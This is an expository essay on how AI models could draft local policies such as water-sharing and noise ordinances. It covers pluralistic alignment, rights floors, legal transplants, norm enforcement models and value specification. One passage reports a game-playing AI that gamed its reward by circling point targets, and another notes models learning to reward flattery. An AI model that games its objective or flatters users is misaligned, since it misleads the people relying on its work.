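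What people do may also differ from what they would endorse. Everyone in the town might pump more at night than the custom allows because their neighbours do, even though most would like it to stop. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think such gaps are common and that a model trained on people's immediate reactions learns what they do instead of what they would endorse. For instance, users want honest answers but in the moment reward agreement and flattery. A norm can also keep people from finding out how unpopular it is. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an authoritarian regime where people consider political talk inappropriate, so nobody finds out how many others dislike the regime.

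It seems better, then, to draft for what residents would accept after reflection. In the method philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her judgements about particular cases, her general principles and her background theories until they fit together. *Justice After Identity* suggests that models could help by finding counterexamples and inconsistent judgements, though it adds that fluent language does not prove moral reliability. But reflection may not produce agreement. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information, citing research in which disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. If half the town still prefers seniority after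 a month of meetings, a model has no basis for announcing what the town "really" wants. The council can ask people whether they want night pumping to stop.

Some norms oppress the people who live under them. Suppose the town's custom keeps women out of the water association, and a widow loses her turn when her husband dies. Leibo and colleagues, whose 2024 theory makes local norms central, say that appropriate behaviour is not always morally good, and give the example of slavery, which people once considered appropriate. Kazeev and Phan stress that many people hold norms that AI companies publicly reject. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and note that physical punishment at home remains lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model that drafted family law to match common practice would have to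 permit such punishment.

### A floor of rights

The usual remedy is a set of basic rights that no local norm may override. Local norms govern everything else. The council could tell the model to follow the town's custom except where it denies someone drinking water or treats women as lesser members.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, looks to human rights for a minimum standard that different communities could share. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. One person might support human rights because life is sacred, another because they are part of a contract between citizen and state, and a third because they have reduced suffering. Gabriel notes that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for human rights.

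He also sees a trade-off. Negative rights, such as freedom from violence, have wide support but give a drafter little guidance. They forbid the town to beat people who take water, but don't determine how many litres anyone gets. Positive rights to goods such as food or health care give more guidance, but fewer people support them. When the UN General Assembly recognised a right to water and sanitation in 2010, 41 countries abstained.

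One objection is that the floor also reflects a particular community's norms. Gabriel draws some evidence for this from a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on principles such as fairness and privacy, but companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The shared terms also meant different things in different documents.

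Kazeev and Phan defend their own floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness against the objection. They concede that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but argue that each item has a benchmark outside people's preferences. Accuracy can be checked against reality, for example, and lawfulness against whether officials apply rules predictably. Tolerance of corruption has no such benchmark, so a model could only learn it by counting opinions.

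This reply works well for the river gauge, because a draft that assumes 1,500 litres a second is wrong in any culture if the river carries 1,000. It works less well for the widow, because a rule that takes away her turn could be accurate, honest and predictable, and also lawful if national law permits it. Kazeev and Phan want their floor to stop a model from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence, but it is hard to see how their four items alone would do this. To protect the widow, the floor needs a commitment to her equal standing, which can't be measured the way a river's flow can.

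One better reply is that a floor can be useful without being timeless. Leibo and colleagues (2025) describe condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes as principles that particular political systems defend for the practical reason that they protect coexistence. The other is that the widow is local too. If she objects to the custom, a council that follows "the local norm" sides with some residents against others, so leaving out the floor isn't neutral either. Whoever sets the floor should still say so openly. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing it in numbered versions, with reasons, so that affected communities can challenge it.

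### The duty to consult Indigenous peoples

Suppose an Indigenous people of 200 fishes near the mouth of the river and holds ceremonies at a pool there. They would be a small minority in any of the head counts above. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, they are instead a people with their own institutions. Article 19 says that states are to consult and cooperate in good faith with the Indigenous peoples concerned, through their own representative institutions. The aim is to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" before adopting and implementing laws or administrative measures that may affect them.

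Governments often read this duty as a duty to seek agreement, while many Indigenous organisations read it as a right to refuse. The Declaration is not a treaty, but an International Labour Organization convention contains a similar duty to consult and binds the countries that ratified it. National law can fall short of both. In 2018, Canada's Supreme Court held that the country's constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples does not apply to making legislation.

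Article 19 requires consultation through a people's own institutions, so a council can't replace it with a survey of individuals or with a model told to answer as a member of the community. Although the article requires consent only before adoption, a council that arrives with a finished 60-page draft has already let the model's draft define the problem. If the draft measures the river only in litres per second, it leaves out the ceremonial pool, and the fishers have to argue that ceremonial use should count at all before they can argue about how much water it should get.

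### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel's paper has been influential in writing on AI because it changes developers' task from finding the true moral theory and building it into machines to finding a fair way to choose principles among people who continue to disagree. He argues that even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone by evidence and reason, so building it in would mean imposing it.

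The principles of justice that a society already endorses are a natural starting point. Gabriel thinks they can guide an AI system up to a point but gives three reasons they are not enough. A society may endorse something oppressive. Decent societies with different ideas of fairness can still conflict, as the town and the valley do. And AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide by country. He considers human rights and two other sources of wider principles.

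Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who didn't know whether she would live above or below the town's pumps would be unlikely to accept a rule that dries out the valley every August. The veil removes the town's advantage of being upstream. But somebody still has to decide which lives she might turn out to have, and if she knows she will live in the town, 700 litres will look fine to her.

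The other method is to choose principles by voting and discussion. Gabriel values this because people's actual endorsement can make a principle legitimate as well as justified. However, he mentions impossibility theorems, which show that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent result breaks some mild condition of reasonableness. He also accepts that voting theory can't settle who has standing to take part, so the boundary problem affects this method as well as the first. Human rights largely avoid the problem, since everyone has them, but they leave most of the water rule undecided.

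People may also agree on a principle without settling how it applies. "A fair share of the river" could mean the same amount per person, the same amount per hectare, or priority for the oldest fields. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a concrete case. He cites findings that in a substantial portion of the comparisons used to train models, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. When a model learns from human ratings, the raters decide these cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares them to judges interpreting vague laws and argues that they have too much discretion and too little scrutiny. A town that tells a model to be fair may therefore get a draft that reflects an unknown rater's idea of fairness.

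### Norms as local and contextual

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that shared principles are the right goal. Their 2024 paper starts from appropriateness, a group's understanding of which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. This understanding varies with place and role, changes over time and is often arbitrary. Some of it is explicit, including laws, and some is implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A water custom also has implicit parts, such as how long a gardener can leave the sluice open before the neighbours mind.

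In their view, societies hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep conflicts under control, even though members disagree about basic values. A single standard for every AI system would probably be a "lowest common denominator" that satisfies nobody. They propose that the company behind a general model should handle basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, while communities adapt their own copies to their own norms.

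Adapting a copy of the model to each community would suit the sharing rules. The town's copy could learn about old fields, and the valley's copy about taking turns. But each copy might draft a rule that assumes most of the river is available to its own community. The 2025 paper notes that groups often assert their norms in ways that affect outsiders, and it relies on negotiation, courts and polycentric governance (several overlapping centres of authority) to handle this. The paper is probably right that such conflicts need institutions more than shared values. However, limiting the total taken from the river would still require a basin authority, which a locally adapted model can't replace.

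Someone in the town also has to adapt the copy. If the water association does it, the copy will learn that women don't belong to the association. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a society finds it much harder to tolerate whole subgroups than odd individuals, and that giving each person a customised assistant doesn't solve this. They also warn that every decision about a shared AI system creates losers, whom society has to keep engaged.

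The 2025 paper disagrees most sharply with Kazeev and Phan about facts. It treats standards of evidence as norms that vary between cultures, whereas Kazeev and Phan treat accuracy as depending only on reality. Both positions have some force here. People in the valley may trust their elders' reading of the river more than the town's gauge, and they will resist a draft that dismisses the elders. But if the town takes 700 litres out of 1,000, the growers will be short of water whichever method they trust.

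### Models that represent more than one view

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a single model to reflect disagreement.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable. Such a model would answer the question about the river by listing seniority, taking turns, equal amounts per hectare and perhaps a price per litre. Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that deciding badly could create false balance.

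A steerable model takes a perspective the user specifies. For example, the council could ask it to write a draft as the rice growers' association would. If the description of the group is too broad, the draft may reflect a stereotype of it.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a reference group would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as:

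P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y an answer and g the group. P_M is the model's probability of giving y, and P_H is the probability of y among the people in g. Suppose someone asks the model 1,000 times whether the town should take 700 litres a second. It should say yes about 700 times if g is the town, but only about 460 times if g is everyone along the river. The formula can't be applied until somebody chooses g. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem when they ask who the target population of a general model like ChatGPT would be.

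For drafting, the Overton version seems the most useful because a council can compare the options before choosing. An ordinance needs one text, and 700 drafts of one kind and 300 of another don't help the council arrive at one. Methods for Overton pluralism have also become simpler. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier method needed a base model, community-specific models and another model to summarise their outputs.

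More recent work mostly questions whether a range of outputs is enough. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a model can change its answer when told to take a perspective and still misrepresent that perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which tested models on decisions in organisations, found that in one domain models reached similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well they followed the intended decision process. A draft may therefore set the right number of litres for the wrong reasons, which would matter as soon as a dry year required a new number. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real value conflicts should stay visible while people deliberate. A council would do this by keeping the growers' objections next to the draft instead of smoothing them over in its wording.

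Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, makes the most far-reaching criticism. He distinguishes varied outputs from a process in which affected people have standing, meaning that they can contest and revise the categories, the evidence and the way a system combines judgements. One of his examples is a two-year project with 30 community organisations to train an image generator to show inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, and the final data contained 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but they judged many pairs neutral. Training had turned the ratings into pairwise preferences by majority vote. Mushkani suggests that some neutral judgements expressed a disagreement or an ambiguity that the method should not have forced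 into a choice. He presents the project, on which he worked, as an illustration and not as proof. Disagreement or ambiguity in the fishers' pool could easily be forced into a choice in the same way.

Kazeev and Phan accept that a question can have several reasonable answers when it involves a real trade-off, such as growth against conservation, but they object to a model reproducing a population's prejudices in proportion to how common they are. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that different groups could each set their own target for a model. It also cites an argument that pluralism has to cover who has the authority to choose values, and in which contexts. Adding perspectives to a model won't solve this, because it is the boundary problem again.

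### When nobody names a community

If a clerk types "draft a rule on drawing water from the river" without saying whose norms to follow, the model uses its default values, as with the 10 p.m. limit in the noise ordinance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "Silicon Valley default" for the preferences that models acquire when developers treat values as uniform. Researchers have also measured slants in the policies that models choose.

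Legal traditions allocate river water differently. English common law and the eastern United States developed riparian rights, which let owners of land along a river make reasonable use of its water if they consider owners downstream. Much of the western United States uses prior appropriation, which gives priority to the first person to put the water to use, wherever they are on the river. The growers could object under riparian rights that the town takes too much, but under prior appropriation their claim would depend on whether they began using the water before the town did. Both traditions are well documented in English, so a model may well adopt one of them, and the clerk may not notice that this choice has decided the main dispute. Kazeev and Phan make a similar point about contract law. If a model assumes American law when a user names no country, that assumption is an accident of its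 training, and the model would do better to ask which country the user means.

Translation can hide differences between communities' norms. Zaghouani cites fieldwork among Wolof speakers in Senegal, for whom *demokaraasi* emphasises solidarity and collective security more than a choice between competing candidates. If a council there asked for a "democratic" water committee, a model that relied on English sources would probably draft rules for elections and terms of office, and might leave out any duty to help a family whose crop has failed.

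The clerk's request can also determine whose interests the draft considers. If it mentions only "the town", the model will probably write for the town's users and leave out the growers, which in effect chooses the enacting jurisdiction as the relevant community. The norms in the draft may still come from elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues describe an AI system's sense of what is appropriate as a deliberate design choice by its owner, who may tell raters to apply a set of instructions much as a jury applies the law. A council that relies on the defaults therefore lets the developer and the people who wrote the training text, most of whom have never seen the river, decide which norms govern it.

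## What happened to laws borrowed from other places

A council that accepts a model's defaults adopts a rule drawn largely from laws written for other places. Lawmakers did much the same long before language models existed, through legal transplants, which are laws that one jurisdiction copies or adapts from another. Researchers can study how transplants worked in their new jurisdictions over decades, which nobody can yet do for AI-drafted rules.

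### Whether meaning moves with the words

Graziadei, in a handbook chapter on legal transplants, traces the modern debate to the 1970s. The best-known work in that debate is Alan Watson's *Legal Transplants* (1974), which challenged the common view that a society's laws grow out of its own life. Watson argued that most legal change comes from borrowing. European lawyers took over much of Roman law centuries after the Roman Empire fell, and in the nineteenth century European codes spread to Latin America, Asia and Africa. He thought lawmakers could make good use of a foreign rule even if they knew little about the society that produced it.

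Pierre Legrand replied in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* that transplants in this sense never happen. Words and ideas cross borders, but they always change when they arrive, because a rule includes the meaning people give its words, and that meaning comes from their own history and habits of thought. Suppose the town on the river copies the American riparian rule of "reasonable use". The judge who hears the first dispute has always seen the oldest fields get water first, so he decides that this is what reasonable use means. By Legrand's account, the town has made a new rule with the same wording as the American one.

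Watson thought it unremarkable that a rule works differently in two countries, since it already works differently for different people in one. A ban on cocaine, for example, means something different to a small dealer who hopes to escape poverty than to neighbours who live among the gangs. He suspected that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses, which seems right. Watson wanted to know where a rule's words and structure came from, while Legrand wanted to know what the rule means in use.

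Legrand's question matters more for local fit, but his answer, that every borrowed rule changes, doesn't help a council tell which ones will work. Max Planck Law's *Do legal theories travel freely?* (2026) compares the process to digestion, a metaphor from Brazilian modernism, in which the receiving culture selects some of what it takes in and transforms it. Researchers can study how well a country adapts a foreign law.

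### The transplant effect

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) compared how well legal institutions work in countries that received their law in different ways. They argue that a law is effective only if people have a reason to use it and judges and lawyers understand it well enough to develop it. Even "do not steal" doesn't settle whether a herder who overgrazes a common pasture is a thief, and people decide that using values they already share. In early twentieth-century China, many firms adopted the new label "limited liability company" but remained unincorporated family businesses.

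Berkowitz and his co-authors studied 49 non-socialist countries. They classed ten, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, as origins, which had developed their formal law mostly at home. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mainly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Eleven of these counted as receptive because they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or their population already knew its basic principles. The remaining 28 counted as unreceptive.

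Japan was receptive to Western law. It introduced that law piecemeal through its courts from the 1870s, drafted codes on the French model, and finally chose a German model that left room for local custom. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Among its few changes, it dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations, apparently without considering the effect on business. When Colombia amended the code at the end of the century, it followed Chile's law and made state approval mandatory, although most other countries had by then relaxed that rule.

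The study measured how well institutions worked by combining five ratings for 1980 to 1995 into one index. The ratings covered the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, the risk that a government would seize property, and the risk that it would repudiate contracts. The analysis also accounted for OECD membership and each country's legal family, meaning whether its law descended from English, French, German or Scandinavian law.

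Receptive countries did as well as the countries where the laws originated, so borrowing in itself made no measurable difference. Unreceptive countries scored about 3 points lower on an index with a maximum of about 22, a gap of 70% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). French law was associated with a smaller drop, 48% of a standard deviation, so how a country received its law mattered more than which legal family it came from. The gap for unreceptive countries remained when Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified disputed cases, such as the United States, and it was larger (87% of a standard deviation) with a different set of ratings for 1997 and 1998.

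They found an indirect link between poor reception and lower national income, through weaker institutions, but no direct link. They estimated that Colombia's income per person in 1994 would have been roughly $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had received its law well.

That estimate is uncertain because countries did not receive their laws at random. Many of the unreceptive countries were colonies, and colonial rule could have damaged their courts and economies regardless of what happened to the legal codes. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21, so it is hard to separate the effect of reception from other advantages of rich countries. The study also had no data on how well the earlier legal orders had worked.

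The classification also leaves out how well the law fit Indigenous peoples. Australia and Canada count as receptive because English settlers knew English law, but the Indigenous peoples there had their own legal orders, and English law was as foreign to them as to anyone in an unreceptive country. A country can score high on an index of courts, contracts and corruption even if its law fits some of its people badly.

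Under the definition of "receptive", lawmakers could adapt a law without changing much of its text, as long as they made an informed choice among alternatives. A council that compares the 10 p.m. limit with two others, hears from the people on the terraces and then keeps 10 p.m. has adapted the rule in this sense. Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously suggest borrowing from places with a similar legal heritage, or spending money on legal information and training before a foreign law takes effect.

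### Rules that match local conditions

The political economist Elinor Ostrom reached a similar view by studying much smaller places. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she looked at communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations, along with some that had failed. She identified eight principles that the long-lasting arrangements had in common. One is that the rules on who may take how much, when and how should match local conditions and the labour, materials or money that users have to contribute.

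Ostrom's irrigation cases in Spain show that rules can fit their local settings and still differ greatly. Farmers in Valencia took water in a fixed order along the canal, whereas in Alicante, where water was scarcer, people could buy and sell rights to it. A drafter who averaged the two systems would probably get a rule that suited neither place. Another of her principles is that most people subject to the rules can take part in changing them, so in her cases local fit and a form of democratic endorsement usually went together.

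Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás tested the principles against 91 case studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found them well supported. They also split the principle on local conditions in two, because a rule can suit a river and its users' customs but still divide costs and benefits badly.

The review does not establish that a well-matched draft causes success. Researchers chose the cases in the 91 studies for their own reasons, and someone who knows that an irrigation system has lasted for centuries may find it easier to see how its rules fit. The communities also had time to correct their rules. A council may do better with a mediocre first draft that residents can revise every year than with a well-matched one that nobody can change.

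### How a strict law can reduce obedience

Neither study explains in detail why people ignore a law that fits badly. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, offer an explanation based on who reports lawbreakers. Police and inspectors witness little lawbreaking themselves. The paper cites 2014 figures from an association of fraud examiners, in which tips accounted for 42.2% of initial fraud detections and law enforcement agencies for 2.2%.

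In their mathematical model, each person has a preferred level of some behaviour, such as how late to play music. She chooses a level and then meets a randomly chosen partner, who could be a neighbour. Her losses are roughly:

a × (own level − preferred level)² + (1 − a) × (own level − partner's level)² + harm from others' behaviour + any fine

When a, a number between 0 and 1, is small, people care mostly about behaving like those around them. The law sets a maximum level. If a law-abiding person reports a partner who exceeds it, the partner pays a fine and has to come down to the maximum. The person who reports gains from this, because the harm falls and so does the mismatch between the two. But someone who has broken the law can't report anyone, because the investigation would expose her too. So each person has to guess how many others will obey before choosing.

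The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. In a town of 100 households, 20 like quiet from ten, 60 like to play music until midnight and 20 until two. Each household lives within earshot of one other, chosen at random. The fine is 100 euros, and an officer catches 10% of breaches without help. A household that wants to play music past the legal limit would pay 50 euros to do so. The table assumes that households expect a neighbour to obey the limit only if that neighbour does not want to play music past it.

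| | Midnight limit | 10 p.m. limit |
|---|---|---|
| Households with no wish to break the limit | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of a fine for breaking it | 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82% | 10% + (90% × 20%) = 28% |
| Average cost of breaking it | 82 euros | 28 euros |
| Households that break it | 0 | 80 |
| Households with music after midnight | 0 | 20 |

The stricter limit leaves the town noisier after midnight than the looser one. The 60 households that stop at midnight would have reported their late neighbours under the looser limit, but they don't under the 10 p.m. limit because they are breaking it themselves. If all 100 households expected one another to keep the 10 p.m. limit, anyone who broke it would be fined, and nobody would gain by breaking it. The same ordinance can therefore succeed or fail depending on how people expect each other to behave, and Acemoglu and Jackson call this expected behaviour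 a norm.

A fine above about 179 euros would also make everyone obey in this example. In the full model, a large enough fine has the same effect. After a small increase, though, fewer people break the law, but those who still do break it by a wider margin, because they now expect to get away with it only when they meet someone as extreme as themselves.

Although a stricter law can reduce obedience, it has the opposite effect when a partner's behaviour does enough harm, because people then obey in order to keep the ability to report. Acemoglu and Jackson show that a very strict law on one behaviour can also increase lawbreaking on another, since people who break the first law can no longer report breaches of the second. In the seaside town, a resident playing music on her terrace at eleven might not call an officer about the scooters.

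This is all theory, which the paper does not test against data. The basic model also assumes that reporting has no downside for the person who does it, which is rarely true among neighbours. According to a Stanford News (2014) article on the research, it is hard to remove the stigma from reporting members of one's own community. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and Jackson add a downside to reporting and find a range of illegal behaviour that everybody tolerates. The town might then have a legal limit of ten but tolerate anything up to eleven.

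### Laws meant to change a norm

In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a law can also help end a custom, but it works better when introduced in small steps. In the version with successive generations, suppose the noise limit moves from midnight to ten all at once. Older residents who obeyed the midnight limit can still report younger ones who break the new one, but they choose not to, because they dine late themselves and prefer neighbours who keep similar hours. Younger residents expect this and ignore the new limit, and some of the lawbreaking becomes permanent.

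If the limit moves in small enough steps, people comply with each one because it is close to what they already do. Each new step starts from a changed norm, so the town can reach a ten o'clock limit with everybody still obeying. The proof applies when people care a great deal about matching others and the authorities catch few breaches themselves. Acemoglu and Jackson gave smoking as a real example in a 2014 column. Bans covered restaurants, cinemas and bars before they reached shared and private offices, and attitudes to smoking changed along the way.

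American civil-rights law, which Acemoglu and Jackson themselves mention, is a stronger counterexample because it clashed openly with the norms of many white Southerners. Racial discrimination and slurs were very common in the South in the late 1950s. Enforcing federal anti-discrimination law fundamentally changed norms there, though it did not end such behaviour completely.

Their model suggests two possible reasons, although they don't analyse the case in this way. Federal enforcement did not depend on white Southerners reporting each other. Discrimination also did great harm to Black Southerners, who had never endorsed the norm that the law attacked and had every reason to report violations. This resembles the case in which a strict law increases obedience. The widow whom custom excludes from the water association is in a similar position. A rule that admits women could work even if most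 members oppose it, if she can complain to an outside authority.

Rapid reform can also have political advantages. Acemoglu and Jackson acknowledge that radical reform, as in the French Revolution, may succeed by breaking the existing balance of power, an effect their model leaves out.

It is hard to show that a law changed a norm, because legislators often act when opinion is already changing. Lane et al. (2023) address this by studying legal thresholds. Driving with 0.079% alcohol in the blood is almost the same act as driving with 0.081%, so if people judge the second much more harshly where the limit is 0.08%, the law is the likely reason. Their experiments in Britain, the United States and China found that laws can affect norms. The method measures how a threshold affects judgements of acts close to it, and doesn't show whether a law could overturn a custom that most people value.

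### Copied bills in American states

Borrowing is also common inside a single country. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, compared nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the American states between 1982 and 2014. They counted how often each word appeared in two bills and calculated a similarity score:

score = 100 × (sum of the products of the two counts for each word) / (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

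The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. If one bill contained only "noise" four times and "fine" three times, and the other contained them three and four times, the score would be 100 × (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 96. Each state's score was the highest its bill received against the bill of any state that had passed the policy earlier. Indiana's 2000 law on leaving newborns safely with the authorities scored 71.2 against Texas's 1999 law. Indiana had lowered the infants' age limit and added protection for the identity of whoever leaves the child.

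Legislatures with lower staff spending, shorter sessions and lower pay copied more. The analysis predicts that a bill in California, whose legislature has the most resources, would score about 21 points lower for copying than one in New Hampshire, whose legislature has the fewest. When Hansen and colleagues analyzed the three resources together, only staff spending was still clearly related to copying, and a check with less restrictive statistical assumptions did not confirm that link. They consider a shortage of staff the likely cause, though it is unproven.

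The 12 policies are not a random sample, and the score ignores word order. "The owner shall notify the officer" and "the officer shall notify the owner" would score 100, although they put the duty on different people. Later work also complicates the idea that small legislatures can't adapt the laws they borrow. In *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, Hansen and Jansa (2021) studied 18 policies and found that poorly resourced legislatures reworked complex policies about as much as well-resourced legislatures did.

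Lawmakers who copy a bill can also copy its errors. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake lawmakers had copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council. Whoever wrote the original may also have their own aims. On two issues described in an article on state lawmaking (LSE, 2015), legislators tended to start from interest groups' model bills instead of other states' experiments.

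Copied laws may also work less well. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022), a publication for state and local officials, that copying reduced success by about 12% in a study of laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation. He added that having the policy at all gets a state "most of the way there". States that copy a lot may have fewer people to run a programme, which could explain some of the difference.

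### How far the comparison with AI drafting goes

Like an understaffed state legislature, a small town that asks a model for an ordinance gets finished text from elsewhere and has few people to check whether it suits the place. Sanders and Schneier suggest that an AI tool could work like adding several people to a legislator's staff, at far lower cost. If legislatures copy laws because they lack staff, such a tool might even reduce copying. But legislative staff also find things out, for example by calling a campsite or asking an officer who works nights, and a model that only writes does not replace that work.

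Unlike a foreign code, a model's draft can be based on local facts. The clerk can give the model the August dinner hours, the number of officers and last year's complaints, and ask for three versions with the reasons for each. This could make the informed choice that Berkowitz and colleagues describe much easier than it was for Japan, and researchers have begun to test whether local facts improve a model's choices. The council also asks for the draft and can reject it, which colonised peoples could not do with the laws they received. For that reason, and because whole legal systems are very different from single ordinances, the 70% figure is not an estimate of the harm from AI drafting.

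A model also blends many sources, whereas Colombia copied mainly one. Blending can remove oddities that appear in only one source, such as a mistaken citation, but it can also produce a harmful law from provisions that were harmless on their own. Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act borrowed provisions that treated corporations as people and allowed religious freedom as a defence in disputes that did not involve the government. Together, these provisions made it possible for businesses to discriminate legally against gay and transgender customers, and lawmakers quickly had to amend the act.

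Blended text is also harder to trace. A draft could have a low similarity score against every existing ordinance and still contain nothing local, so original wording is poor evidence that anyone has adapted the rule. A council that copies another town's ordinance can ask that town how many complaints it received and whether a court struck anything down, but a blended draft has no single source town to ask. The clerk could look for the existing ordinance closest to the draft and call the people who live under it.

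## Ways to state values for a policy drafter

Before an AI system drafts a policy, a council can give it a value specification, which is a statement of goals, limits or principles to guide its proposals. Researchers have developed several kinds, which differ in form and in who writes them.

| Method | Form of the specification | Who writes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | A request in ordinary language | The official who wants the draft | The model fills the gaps from its defaults |
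| Welfare formula | A score for each possible rule | Officials or economists | The choice of formula can decide the outcome |
| Learning from votes | No text, only a record of votes | People who try out rules and vote on them | A majority can outvote everybody else |
| Public principles | Short statements with broad support | A sample of the public, with researchers as editors | Vague wording, and no order of priority |
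| Interviews | Descriptions of what people care about when they choose | Participants, with a model as interviewer | The interviewer can influence the answers |

### Plain instructions

The clerk of the town on the river might write: "Draft a rule on drawing water. Leave 500 litres a second for the valley, give the oldest fields priority and keep fines low." Every councillor can understand this and propose changes before the model drafts anything. But if the river falls to 450 litres a second in a dry August, the town can't leave 500 for the valley, and the instruction doesn't make clear whether the town must stop pumping or how it should share the shortage with the valley.

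*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains such gaps by comparing AI systems with people who work under contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker should do and earn in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that such contracts are usually impossible. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

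Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw the situation, or because more thought and drafting didn't seem worth the effort. Others concern facts a court could not verify. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or want a judge to decide later with better information. Sometimes one side keeps quiet to protect an advantage. For example, the owner of the town's campsite might know that his well is failing and not mention it while the council discusses who may use the river.

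Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels to most of these reasons in AI and conclude that errors in specifying a system's goals are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right response to every request.

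Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply unwritten terms. A local lawyer would take for granted that the fire brigade may draw water without a permit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can use such background too. Language models have learned a lot of it from their training text, but much of what they learned reflects the law and custom of other places, like the 10 p.m. limit in the noise ordinance.

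A longer instruction leaves fewer gaps, but some will always remain. It may be more useful for the council to ask the model to mark every provision the instruction didn't cover, so that the council can decide those points itself. The model could miss some, so someone who knows the river should also read the unmarked provisions.

### A welfare formula

A formula replaces vague words with a score for each possible rule. Officials or economists estimate how much each group would benefit, choose a way to combine the benefits, and have a system look for the rule with the best result. The weighted sum multiplies each group's benefit b by a weight w, often the group's share of the population, and adds up the products:

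W = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃

The maximin rule considers only the group that does worst under each option and chooses the option where that group gets the most:

choose the rule with the largest value of min(b₁, b₂, b₃)

Suppose the town on the river has three districts, with 55%, 25% and 20% of its people, and the council has three drafts of a rule for sharing the town's water. The table shows how much each district benefits from each draft, on a scale from 0 to 10.

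| | Largest district (55%) | Middle district (25%) | Smallest district (20%) | Weighted sum | Lowest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Rule B | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5.7 | 2 |
| Rule C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

If people vote for whatever benefits their own district most, rule A wins with 55% of the vote. Rule B has the highest weighted sum:

(0.55 × 6) + (0.25 × 8) + (0.20 × 2) = 5.7

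Maximin selects rule C, because no district gets less than 5. A councillor could therefore defend any of the three as best for the town, even if the whole council agreed on every number in the table.

Majority voting ignores how much people gain or lose. The largest district gains 1 point if the town adopts A instead of B, while the middle district loses 5. B would still have the highest weighted sum, by 5.3 to 5.0, if the smallest district got nothing from it. Maximin would choose C even if C gave every district only 2.1, because the smallest district gets 2 under B. Errors in the estimates can also change the result. If the middle district's real benefit from B were 5 instead of 8, B's weighted sum would fall to 4.95 and C would come first.

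Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from welfare economics that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on people's assessments of their own well-being. Somebody also has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and the outcome will go against some people's values. A council that uses a formula should therefore debate it before anyone knows which draft it favours. It also has to decide what counts as a benefit, such as litres, income or, in the Capability Approach, what people are actually able to do and be.

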